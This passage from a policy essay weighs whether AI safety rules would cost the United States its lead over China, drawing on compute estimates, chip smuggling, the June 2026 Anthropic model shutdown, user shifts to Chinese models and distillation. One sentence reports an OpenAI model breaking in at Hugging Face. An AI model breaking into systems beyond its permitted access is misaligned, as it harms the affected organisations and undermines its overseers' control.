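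Anthropic is now running a small version of this experiment. On 30 November it announced that it would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026) notes that Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, and describes the shorter period as a sign of the commercial pressure on the labs. On the same assumption of 20%, a 14-day wait would delay a lab by just over two days.

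Anthropic has also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei called this "substantial", because the leading American labs are usually within a few months of each other, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. Six weeks is 15% to 35% of a lead of four to nine months. But one company's delay reduces the national lead only if no other American lab has a model as good. If a law delayed every American lab, none could make up for another's delay.

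### Where the answer changes

The following figures show how the cost rises with the strictness of the rule. They all assume that Chinese labs keep their present pace.

| Rule | What American labs lose | When a lead of 4 to 9 months would be gone |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety framework and reporting incidents | A few days | Not from this rule alone |
| Annual outside audits | Probably a few more days | Not from this rule alone |
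| Government access for 30 days before release | Up to 1 month, for releases only | Not from this rule alone |
| 90-day approval before release, while training continues | 3 months, for releases only | Not from this rule alone |
| 90-day wait before using a model in research | About 15 days per model, if it speeds research by 20% | After 8 to 18 models |
| 90-day halt in training for each model | 3 months per model | With the second or third model |
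| Limit that halves the pace of progress | 6 months per year | After 8 to 18 months |
| Complete pause | 1 month per month | After 4 to 9 months |

SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois audit law belong in the first two rows, and the voluntary tests under the June 2026 executive order belong in the third. For these rules, the claim that regulation gives up the American lead is weak. The MONITOR Act's requirement for approval before release could have a noticeable effect on customers if the regulator took a long time, but a much smaller effect on capability.

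The claim becomes plausible for rules that stop training or hold back the use of models inside the lab. The SAFE AI Act draft could lead to such rules because it would allow limits on how fast capabilities grow, and Amodei's own proposals could too. Parekh reports that he wants mandatory testing that could block internal training as well as releases, and thresholds above which a lab could not train or deploy a model without matching improvements in safety.

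The length of a delay matters more than the kind of rule that causes it. A strict licensing law would slow the labs only a little if the regulator approved models in two weeks, but a great deal if approval took a year.

### How much compute each country has

Alexander wrote before Washington approved large chip sales to China, so his tenfold figure needs an update. 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, reports Epoch AI's October estimate that the United States has acquired 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022, and 78% of the compute added in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the chips but only about 10% of the compute, because it relies more on weaker chips. By this estimate, the American lead is about sevenfold.

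Estimates differ mostly because they count different things:

| Source | What it counts | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Alexander, 2025 | Total computing power | 10-fold |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | AI compute acquired since 2022 | About 7-fold |
| Rhodium Group, December 2026 | American AI compute against all that Chinese firms can use | 6- to 7-fold in 2027 under looser policies |
| Wu Hequan, September 2026 | Computing capacity in general | About 2-fold |

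The Rhodium Group's figures come from its *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026). Wu, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, put the US share of global computing capacity at 46% and China's at 21%, according to Li's *China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (2026). His figures are less informative about frontier training, which needs specialised chips.

Another rough check gives an answer similar to Epoch AI's. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) put the world total in January at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, a unit that measures computing power by the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match it. If America owned three-quarters of that, it had at least 11 million. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, roughly a third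 of China's compute, which implies a Chinese total of about two million. America's lead would then be five- to sixfold.

Smuggling makes all these figures uncertain. Epoch AI's range is 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and colleagues, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China, and points out that China records 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports shipping there. Part of the difference is innocent, since China records where goods were made while Taiwan records where it sends them, and some of the servers contain no restricted chips. But the high average price of servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia suggests that many of those servers do contain restricted chips.

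Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, put this rented capacity at the equivalent of one million H100s in 2026 and forecast 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The forecast dates from October, before BIS issued a rule in mid-November that, according to Rhodium Group, closes the loophole that let Chinese developers rent American chips in overseas data centres, and adds licence requirements for five countries with a high risk of smuggling.

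The smaller American lead hardly affects Alexander's conclusion about safety rules. By his conversion, a sevenfold lead is worth 10 to 20 months, compared with 12 to 24 for a tenfold lead. A 2% cost loses three to six days either way.

### Chip sales compared with safety rules

Alexander argues that people worried about China should care far more about chips than about safety rules. He cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, of the compute each country would add in 2026. Without smuggling, America would add 31 times as much as China. With smuggling at its usual rate, it would add ten times as much. If Washington also allowed sales of one of Nvidia's better chips, it would add about twice as much.

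By the same conversion, a fall from tenfold to twofold equals a loss of eight to 17 months, about 80 times the effect of a 2% training cost. This overstates the immediate loss, because the projections cover only one year's new chips, and the chips each country already has would soften the change. Even after correcting for this, the loss would still be much larger than the effect of the training cost.

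Washington has since allowed sales of the weaker H200, which is still useful for frontier work. The Institute for Progress (IFP) found that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters in December 2025 mainly used chips of the H200's generation. BIS approved more than 879,000 chips for China in six months. If all of them had arrived, and each had been equivalent to one H100, they would have raised China's total of about two million by some 44% and shortened the US compute lead by two to four months. Only a small share arrived before Nvidia stopped the shipments, so the lead shrank by much less.

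Rhodium Group has modelled how the lead could change under two American policies. If Trump takes a transactional approach and lets Chinese companies use compute from American cloud providers, the lead peaks at sevenfold in 2027 and falls by 2030 to fivefold, or to threefold if China also succeeds in expanding its own chip production. If Washington instead enforces its controls strictly and withdraws the H200 licences, the lead rises from sixfold to twelvefold in 2027. By 2030 it would reach 17-fold if Chinese production grew slowly, or fall to fivefold if it grew quickly. Rhodium Group thinks a muddled policy between the two is more likely than either.

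The difference between a sevenfold and a twelvefold lead is worth about three to six months, at least as much as one 90-day delay. Amodei gives a similar answer to people who worry about China. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei supports three chip-control bills, the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security Acts, and believes America is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. The argument works for an approval period, but not for an open-ended pause, which would eventually use up whatever time the controls had gained.

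### Opponents of regulation who favour chip sales

Alexander accuses some opponents of safety regulation of inconsistency because they warn that small costs will lose the race, then support sales that could shorten the American lead by many months. His main example is David Sacks, who he writes strongly opposed safety regulation and was instrumental in attempts to dismantle export controls and anti-smuggling efforts. Krishnan, who disagrees with Alexander about regulation, agrees that there is "a lot of motivated reasoning" among critics of AI safety.

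Supporters of chip sales answer that selling to China protects America's position in the long run. As IFP describes the argument, limited sales could slow the growth of the Chinese industry, help American companies keep their market share and take customers from Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer. IFP also warns, though, that sales would erode America's main advantage. According to Rhodium Group, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and others argue that tighter controls would speed up China's move to self-reliance. They also regard AI that helps build better AI as another step in the technology's normal development.

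These views can be consistent. Someone who doesn't expect a decisive moment in the race may reasonably value China's long-term dependence over a temporary lead in compute. But the few days of delay that disclosure rules cause should matter even less to that person.

Alexander doubts that selling American chips to China would create lasting dependence, because China could use them while developing its own. Beijing's limits on H200 purchases in 2026 support his view. Huawei is still far behind Nvidia, though. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much total compute as Nvidia. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) expected Huawei's output to fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027, even on very generous assumptions about Huawei's production.

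Some supporters of chip sales argue that scarcity forces Chinese researchers to become more efficient. Alexander replies that Chinese models are no more efficient than American ones. He adds that if scarcity were so helpful, strict safety rules should help American labs too, a conclusion that nobody who makes the argument accepts. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) quotes Chinese analysts who concede that tighter controls could limit access to advanced computing power, but expect demand for cheap AI services to hasten the shift to domestic chips.

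The charge of inconsistency is some evidence about priorities, but it does not settle whether a particular rule would shrink the American lead, because Sacks could be wrong about chips and still be right about a pause.

### Rules that may protect the lead

Some safety rules could help the United States stay ahead. A Chinese company that stole the weights of the best American model could catch up overnight, so a rule that prevented one theft might save more time than labs lose to all the disclosure rules. Alexander points out that SB 53 requires large developers to report how they secure unreleased weights against theft or tampering by outsiders or their own staff.

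Krishnan replies that weights are worth billions of dollars and that labs already protect them accordingly. He also sees no evidence that theft drives Chinese progress. But commercial incentives have left a lot of security work undone. Amodei says that the delay to Anthropic's next model helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The number doesn't measure how serious they were, but Anthropic already had strong commercial reasons to fix the serious ones before the delay. However, SB 53 only requires a company to describe its security, so the law helps prevent theft only if the description leads the company to improve that security.

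Tracking where advanced chips are may do more to extend the American lead. Safety advocates want hardware that lets governments verify chip locations, partly because a future international agreement would need it. The same hardware would expose smuggling. If smuggled chips make up a third of China's compute, removing them would make the American lead in compute one and a half times as large, adding two to four months to its lead time. Chips already in China would be hard to recover, so the gain would come from preventing new shipments.

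Alexander also suggests that American safety rules might help officials and researchers in China who want similar rules there. If they succeeded, Chinese labs would slow down too. This is more speculative than the effect on smuggling, since Beijing has its own reasons for regulating or not.

### Whether light rules prevent harsher ones

Governments often overreact after a disaster. Alexander fears that even a small AI incident, such as a terrorist group making a handful of people ill with an AI-assisted weapon, could provoke the kind of government reaction that aviation faced after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He thinks light rules are probably worthwhile if they halve the chance of a catastrophe and add 1% to training costs.

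Light safety rules could save a lab time overall by preventing an accident that would lead Congress to stop training. As a rough test, suppose the stop would last six months and the rules delay a lab by six days. If the rules halve the chance of such an accident, they save time on average when that chance would otherwise be above about 7%. If they reduce it by only a tenth, it would have to be above about 33%. Whether the rules save time therefore depends on how well they prevent accidents, which nobody has measured.

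Krishnan worries about the opposite effect. He thinks modest guardrails create a regulatory apparatus that then expands, as in finance after 2008 and aviation after 2001. American AI laws have moved somewhat in that direction, since Illinois added annual audits to duties like those California had introduced. But finance and aviation both tightened their rules after a disaster, so they support Alexander's fear at least as well as Krishnan's.

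The events of 2026 also suggest that accidents lead to stricter rules. The OpenAI model's break-in at Hugging Face led Trump to consider new controls, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives the incident as one of two reasons to slow the industry down. SB 53 had been in force for about half a year by then, but it prevented neither the break-in nor the demand for stricter rules that followed. A duty to test models more thoroughly before internal use might have done more, but it would also have taken the labs more time.

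## Customers lost when American models are restricted

According to Fortune (2026), American labs are still ahead in capability but are losing to Chinese labs in the competition for users. Safety rules that restrict American models could drive more customers away if customers are leaving because they fear losing access, but would matter much less if they are leaving because Chinese models are cheaper.

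### Why doubt about access matters

If an American lab has to switch a model off, any product that depends on the model stops working. A business that has copied an open-weight model to its own machines can keep running it, whatever the developer or a government later decides. Restrictions on American models, and the fear of future ones, therefore make open-weight models more attractive.

The fear of losing access matters less when the American model is much better. Suppose an American model is worth $1 million a year more to a business than the best open-weight alternative, and suddenly losing it would cost the business $3 million. The business should keep the American model unless it thinks the chance of a withdrawal is above one in three each year. If the American model is worth only $100,000 more, the threshold falls to about 3%. American labs therefore lose more customers over doubts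 about access as Chinese models improve.

The business could also keep the American model and prepare a substitute. If having the substitute ready cut the cost of a withdrawal to $300,000, the threshold in the second case would rise from 3% back to one in three.

Delaying a model's release does less harm than withdrawing it later, because customers have not yet built anything on the new model and can keep using the old one.

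### What rivals offered during the June 2026 shutdown

The closest thing to a test came in June 2026, when a Commerce Department order led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 18 days. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's assurance that its other models would stay available, so customers lost one new model but could still buy from Anthropic.

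Z.ai began rolling out GLM-5.2 the next day under a licence that lets anyone use and change it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts*. Gordon (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* that Z.ai contrasted its approach with models "subject to withdrawal by a handful of rules at any moment". Z.ai's shares rose by more than 30% the following Monday.

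Sakana AI, a Tokyo start-up, advertised its new Fugu Ultra as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Fugu is a language model that divides a task among other companies' models and combines their work. Fable 5 was not among those models because the public could not use it, according to the company's launch post, *Sakana Fugu*. Fugu can switch to other models if it loses one supplier, but broad controls on American models could still weaken it.

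Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, add an open model that Rio de Janeiro's city government built on Alibaba's Qwen. They argue that all three announcements were responses to American policy. The order clearly gave Z.ai and Sakana a selling point, but the products themselves were already well advanced:

- Rio de Janeiro City Hall (2026) had presented its Rio 3 family of open models on 2 April, ten weeks before the order.
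- Sakana had already tested Fugu with nearly 500 early users. Its spokesperson called the timing "entirely coincidental", according to The Next Web's *A Tokyo startup and a Beijing security firm just launched AI tools* (2026).
- Z.ai could not have trained GLM-5.2 in a day.

### How foreign governments and companies reacted

Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge told Gordon that no government had previously ordered a developer to restrict a model by nationality. He expected companies and governments to look at models from outside the United States, including capable Chinese models and those of Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada.

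Few of the reactions involved a switch to China. The founder of Upstage, a South Korean start-up, called for his country to become as self-reliant as possible. India was debating a $5 billion fund for its own AI. Japan suggested it might turn to OpenAI for help with cybersecurity, which would replace one American supplier with another. Sakana's co-founder Ren Ito said that American models "remain important to Asia" and urged Washington to protect its allies' access.

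Graylin and Rosenwasser think the lost trust will be hard to repair. They point out that even Palantir, an American defence contractor, advised customers to use open-weight models so that they could "control their fate". They also note that Singapore's national model and the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think build on Qwen. But K2-Think came out in 2025, before the June order, so the order cannot explain its use of Qwen.

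### What users did

*Quantitative Analysis* (2026) tracked the shutdown on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can send requests to hundreds of competing models. It counted tokens, the short pieces of text that models process.

| Week in June 2026 | Anthropic | Z.ai | Z.ai, DeepSeek, Xiaomi, MiniMax and Tencent together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8, before Fable 5 | 19.1% | 0% | 66.8% |
| 9–15, release and withdrawal | 20.7% | 0% | 67.6% |
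| 16–22, GLM-5.2 available | 17.7% | 4.7% | 67.2% |
| 23–29, Fable 5 still off | 17.6% | 6.7% | 65.8% |

The five Chinese developers' combined share fell slightly after the order, so Z.ai's gain came largely from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Tencent. The conclusion in the analysis is instead that Z.ai took the share Anthropic lost. The combined share of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also fell, from 32.3% to 29.4%, while developers outside the table gained share.

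Anthropic's traffic fell by only 5%, from 5.95 trillion tokens in the second week to 5.63 trillion in the fourth. It was still well above the roughly 4.6 trillion in the first week, before Fable 5 was available.

These shares are rough. The table shows no share for Z.ai in the first two weeks, although according to the same analysis, Z.ai's older model, GLM-5.1, handled about 63 billion tokens a day, nearly 2% of the total. Developers also like to try new models, so GLM-5.2 would probably have gained users even without the order.

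Anthropic gained ground among businesses after Fable 5 returned. *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures from Ramp, which tracks its business customers' AI spending. In July, Anthropic's share of those businesses rose 1.1 points to 43.5%, the largest gain of any lab. The share paying for platforms that host open models also grew, from 4.5% in January to 6.1% in July, but Ramp's economist found that this had not yet reduced spending on OpenAI or Anthropic.

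The shutdown was a mild test, however, because even after its return, Fable 5 made up only 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic. An order that removed an older, widely used model for several months could do far more damage. Eighteen days may also have been too short to show how large companies would react. DoorDash, the food delivery company, estimates that it would need six months to replace one Chinese model embedded in a larger system, and replacing an American one could take as long.

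### What OpenRouter's figures leave out

Graylin and Rosenwasser write that Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% of OpenRouter's traffic in late 2024 to roughly 61% among the top models in 2026. ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage* reports that a study of 100 trillion tokens by OpenRouter and the investor Andreessen Horowitz found a share of 1.2% in late 2024, which matches their starting figure, and nearly 30% at times in 2025.

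The June order cannot have caused this rise, because Dataconomy reported the 61% figure in February. Among American companies using OpenRouter, Chinese models overtook American ones in March, according to Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site. Chinese models' share of those companies' tokens reached 63% in the first week of July, just after the shutdown, but eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) reported roughly 60% later that month.

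OpenRouter also covers only part of the market. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) notes that OpenRouter's data exclude direct requests to developers, use through cloud platforms and consumer apps, and models that companies run on their own machines. Excluding direct sales and consumer apps probably understates the American share, because OpenAI and Anthropic sell so much that way, but excluding models run on companies' own machines understates the use of open-weight models, many of which are Chinese.

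Focusing on the top models narrows the sample further. In the week to 22 November, OpenRouter handled 210 trillion tokens. The six Chinese models in the top nine accounted for 111 trillion of these, and the three American ones for 19 trillion. The other 80 trillion, 38% of the total, went to models outside the top nine.

Token counts are also a poor measure of spending. Fable 5.2 costs $40 per million output tokens, while DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash costs $0.60 outside peak hours. If a customer spent $40 on each, DeepSeek would process 98.5% of the tokens for half the money. Free promotions also inflated some Chinese models' token counts, as Dataconomy points out.

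American labs do better in OpenRouter's spending data. In software implementation, the largest category, Claude Opus 5.5 took 22% of spending and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came second with 10.1%, according to 陈's *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* (2026).

A wider survey found the same difference between use and spending. For Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026), the polling company Morning Consult questioned nearly 400 decision-makers at American businesses in September. 岳 (2026), in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍！*, reports these results:

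| Share among American businesses | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Open models, by tokens | 11% | 19% |
| Open models, by spending | 6% | 4% |
| Anthropic, by spending on direct model access | 40% | 55% |

Models from Chinese developers accounted for 89% of spending on open models, or about 3.6% of all model spending. Menlo invests in Anthropic, so it has an interest in such results, but Anthropic also gained in Ramp's separate data.

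### Price and customisation

In November 2026, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China published a seven-month investigation into why American companies use Chinese models. Their joint report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) names cost, customisation and near-frontier performance as the causes, and says the United States has no open-weight alternative that can compete on price and performance. None of its five main findings lists fear of losing access to American models as a reason.

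Airbnb, one of the companies the committees examined, runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Chinese models help Airbnb handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash has approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families. Neither company has paid a Chinese developer, so spending data can leave out much of the use of Chinese models.

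Other companies have also emphasised cost. Lindy, a San Francisco start-up with 25 employees, switched from Claude to DeepSeek in June, when its monthly AI bill exceeded its payroll. 凤凰网's *狂降95%成本！美国大厂疯狂“白嫖”中国AI，背后真相却让人心酸* (2026) reports that the switch cut the cost of running models by about 95%. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, made GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.7 its engineers' default models and nearly halved its AI spending.

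Customisation matters more to companies with specialised work. Thomson Reuters adapted Qwen for document review that it had previously done with Claude, and the legal software company Harvey built a model on Kimi K3. But Menlo found that only 10% of AI developers further train models themselves, according to 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026). Price is therefore probably the main reason for most switches.

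Around the time of the shutdown, several American companies also moved away from flat-rate subscriptions, which Digital Today links to the Chinese lead on OpenRouter that month. This pricing change makes it harder to attribute any switch to Chinese models in June to the government's order.

Businesses could face limits on access to Chinese models too. The House report notes that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. A business could keep a version it had already downloaded but might not get the next one.

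### Would a safety law have the same effect?

People who expect safety rules to drive customers away can argue that businesses care about losing access to a model, whichever law the government uses to restrict it. All three federal proposals would let officials block dangerous models, and customers might worry that officials could later withdraw a model they rely on. The June order has already made lawyers more cautious. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the controls, and advises companies to require AI suppliers to show that they can substitute another model.

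Alternatively, customers may react more to surprise than to regulation itself. Anthropic's customers had no notice in June. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, observes that the government already tests frontier models but has no published standard for which findings lead to which restrictions. A law that set this standard, required models to be tested before release and gave developers a right of appeal would make a sudden withdrawal less likely.

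Such a law might even attract customers. In a 2024 Menlo survey that Willison (2024) quotes, 46% of organisations cited security and safety as a reason for changing models, slightly more than the 44% who cited price. But most businesses probably take "security" to mean protecting their data more than preventing catastrophes.

The second reading is more convincing for audits and testing before release, since neither takes away a model that customers already use. The first is more convincing for a power to recall models, especially if the government could use it whenever a model had a dangerous ability. Hoefer warns that nearly every frontier model has some ability that officials could call sensitive. He contrasts that standard with a narrower test of whether the model lets an attacker do more than other models already allow. A testing law would also reassure customers less if Commerce could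 still bypass it with another letter.

Several kinds of data would help to decide between these readings, and to separate both from the effect of price:

- Customers' nationality. The order was aimed at foreigners, while low prices appeal to everyone. If fear of losing access drove the switch, foreign customers should have moved more than American ones.
- How customers run the new model. A business worried about access would download the weights or make sure that several companies could host them. One that only wanted a lower price could use whichever service was cheapest.
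- Spending by the same customers before June and after July. This would separate those who left for good from those who tried GLM-5.2 and came back.
- The response to a rule with a known starting date. A federal approval law would be a better test than New York's RAISE Act, which only requires disclosure. If customers stayed through predictable reviews but left after sudden withdrawals, that would support the second reading.

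## Whether China would overtake a slower America

Chinese labs might not keep their present pace, although estimates of how soon a strict rule would erase the American lead usually assume they would. They learn a great deal from American labs, so slower American progress could slow them too. China might also hold back, either for its own reasons or under an agreement with the United States.

### How Chinese labs follow American ones

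In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander describes China's strategy as "fast follow". China expects to need about ten years to catch up in chip production. Until then it accepts weaker models, and relies on smuggled chips and American advances to keep the gap to one or two years instead of four or five. Meanwhile it tries to deploy AI in robots, drones and factories faster than America does. Alexander draws mostly on personal conversations, so this is an informed guess. The measured gap is now shorter than the one he describes.

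Chinese labs can follow American ones without stealing from them. Chinese researchers read American papers, use American products and study what the models produce. They also learn just from knowing that something works. OpenAI hid the full reasoning of its o1 model and did not publish the training method. The DeepSeek researchers who built R1 therefore had to find their own method, but they already knew that one existed.

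ChinaTechNews' *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (2026) summarises an analysis that compares America to a speedboat and China to the water skier it pulls. If the boat slows, the skier has to slow too. But the comparison leaves out the delay, since a lab six months behind still has six months of American progress to learn from after the American labs stop.

### Distillation

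The most direct way for a lab to follow a stronger one is distillation, which means training on the stronger model's answers. A lab that wants its model to repair software could let the model attempt each repair many times and reward the attempts that work, but this takes a lot of compute. Collecting finished repairs from Claude and training the model to imitate them takes much less. ChinaTechNews cites Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who attributes China's reliance on distillation to its limited computing power.

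In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted more than 16 million exchanges: over 13 million by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Such a quick switch to the newest American model is good evidence that MiniMax was following US labs.

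The counts do not measure how much the Chinese models improved. DeepSeek's total is small compared with the roughly 800,000 examples it used to distil its own R1 into smaller models. Anthropic also campaigns for tighter controls on China, so it has an interest in presenting Chinese progress as copied.

Anthropic's disclosures of 10 September 2026 mainly concern misuse. The company said foreign actors, some of them in China, Russia and Iran, had used Claude for cyberattacks, influence operations, surveillance and fraud, and to support weapons development. It described five cases in which using Claude could have helped with biological weapons. The misuse suggests that people in China can use Claude even though Anthropic does not serve the country, but it is not evidence that Chinese labs trained models on Claude's answers.

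Distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, helps a lab catch up much more than it helps it get ahead. A model trained only this way has little left to learn once it can match those answers. Outsiders also can't distil a model before its developer releases it. If a law made American labs wait 90 days before each release but let them keep training, Chinese labs would wait 90 days longer to copy each new model. That would offset part of the time the American labs lost, and the American lead in unreleased models might even grow.

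### What Chinese labs have worked out for themselves

Chinese labs also do original research, which they could continue if American labs stopped. Three examples are well known:

- In February 2024, DeepSeek published a cheaper way to train a model by trial and error, called group relative policy optimisation. Earlier methods usually needed a second large model to estimate how good each answer was. DeepSeek's method has the model answer a question several times and rewards the answers that score above the group's average. DeepSeek later used it to train R1.
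- In May 2024, DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention, which compresses what a model stores about the text it has already read. DeepSeek reported that this cut the memory needed by 93% compared with its previous model.
- In 2025, Moonshot trained Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters, using an adapted version of Muon. The American researcher Keller Jordan and his colleagues had published Muon, a training algorithm, the year before.

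The Muon example shows how hard it is to separate following from invention. The idea was American, but Moonshot worked out how to scale it to a much larger model and published the result, which American labs could then use.

DeepSeek denies deliberately distilling OpenAI's models to train R1. In its September 2025 *Nature* paper, it said the web pages used to train the underlying model contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. A lab can therefore learn from American models without querying them.

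Graylin and Rosenwasser think American chip controls may have sped up Chinese progress by forcing China to build cheaper and more self-sufficient AI. This is compatible with Alexander's view that Chinese models are no more efficient than American ones, because American labs can adopt useful methods that Chinese labs invent. Chinese labs would probably keep improving without American models to follow, but more slowly, because they have far less compute for testing new ideas.

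### When following turns into overtaking

A follower can overtake only if the leader stops for long enough. Suppose American labs lead by six months and stop all frontier work for a year. For the first six months, Chinese labs can still learn from existing American models, so they might close the gap at about their usual pace. After that they have to find their own way. If P is the length of the pause in months, L is the American lead, and q is the pace of Chinese labs on their own as a share of their present pace, then at the end of a pause longer than the lead

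Chinese lead = q × (P − L)

The table applies this to a six-month American lead and measures the result in months of progress at today's pace.

| Length of American pause | Chinese labs keep their full pace | Half pace | Quarter pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Level | Level | Level |
| 12 months | China 6 months ahead | 3 months ahead | 1.5 months ahead |
| 24 months | China 18 months ahead | 9 months ahead | 4.5 months ahead |

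Nobody has measured q. It is probably well above zero, because China does original research, and probably below one, because China is short of compute. So even if China is a fast follower, a long American pause would still put the US lead at risk. The main difference is that China would not get as far ahead.

If American labs slowed to half their current pace, Chinese labs would catch up in about a year. They would then pull ahead only if they could progress faster than half the current American pace on their own.

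The United States might also recover a lost lead. American labs have several times as much compute as Chinese labs, and they could learn from Chinese models just as Chinese labs now learn from American ones, especially if China kept publishing the weights. Recovery would be harder if Beijing stopped Chinese labs from publishing their best models, or if those models sped up Chinese research so much that the gap kept growing.

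### Does China already hold back?

Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that Americans who wait for China to regulate AI have overlooked that it already does. China has issued AI rules since 2021 and reviews public AI services before launch, yet its industry has moved quickly. They also point out that Beijing discouraged Chinese labs from buying Nvidia's H200 chips. In their view, a country racing to build the most capable models regardless of the consequences would not refuse better chips.

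China's rules are mainly about political control, and a lab in Hangzhou can train a much larger model without passing a safety test first. China's experience is good evidence that AI can progress rapidly even when models are reviewed before release, but it gives little reason to expect that Beijing would match an American limit on training.

The H200 argument is also weaker than when Graylin and Rosenwasser published it on 1 July 2026, because Beijing relaxed its limits on the chip that same month. Even when Beijing was refusing the chip, it could still have been racing, since a government that expects a long contest may accept weaker chips now to build up its own suppliers.

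Alexander offers another reason to think China is not rushing to develop advanced AI. He believes most Chinese decision-makers, except DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, do not expect AI to improve itself to a level far beyond humans. If they did, he argues, they would worry more about being a year or two behind. Their view might explain Beijing's patience so far, but it wouldn't stop Chinese labs from continuing their ordinary work during an American pause.

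Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, goes further and rejects the trade between safety rules and national security. Abiri teaches law at Peking University and has an affiliation with Yale, and the article is academic work, not Chinese policy. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race, and argues that it rests on three false promises:

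- Lasting leads. AI capabilities spread so fast that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. Abiri thinks it makes no sense to give up safety permanently for such a brief advantage.
- Faster innovation. He argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and can attract investment. He cites research on environmental regulation, including a review that found generally small effects on competitiveness.
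- Greater security. He expects deregulation to help hostile states with information warfare, then to spread the ability to make biological weapons, and finally to lead countries to deploy systems they cannot control.

If each country drops its safeguards because it fears the other, both become less safe, which Abiri calls mutually assured deregulation.

His argument is strongest as a case against scrapping light rules, which reduce the lead only a little. It is weaker as a case for a pause. If the gap is small, a country that stops will lose its lead sooner, even if that lead would not have lasted anyway. The comparison with environmental law also fits a pause less well, because a carmaker can meet an emissions standard with a cleaner engine, but a lab can comply with a training ban only by stopping.

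### What Chinese officials and labs have promised

China's leaders talk openly about the risks of AI. ChinaTechNews reports that Xi Jinping called for strong regulation and oversight at the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai. On 23 September, China's ambassador to the United Nations, Fu Cong, asked the Security Council for a "consensus-based global governance framework". Neither statement commits China to a particular test or limit.

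China has made a few more specific promises. It signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, in which 28 countries and the European Union recognised that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons.

Z.ai signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and MiniMax joined later. Signatories promised to publish a safety framework, set thresholds for severe risks, and not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. In December 2024, DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese companies signed separate commitments through a Chinese industry alliance, including a commitment to test their models for dangers.

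All these company commitments are voluntary, and Chinese developers have published less about how they carry them out than their American rivals. METR's 2025 comparison of 12 companies' frontier safety policies included no Chinese developers.

### The labs' call to slow down

For years, leading American labs said they could not slow down because China would not. Graylin and Rosenwasser recall that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind made the point together at the World Economic Forum.

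In June 2026, Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, called for binding rules in the United States without waiting for China. He wants outside experts to test every model above a computing threshold for four dangers:

- cyberattacks;
- biological weapons;
- loss of control over AI systems;
- automated research that could make the other three worse.

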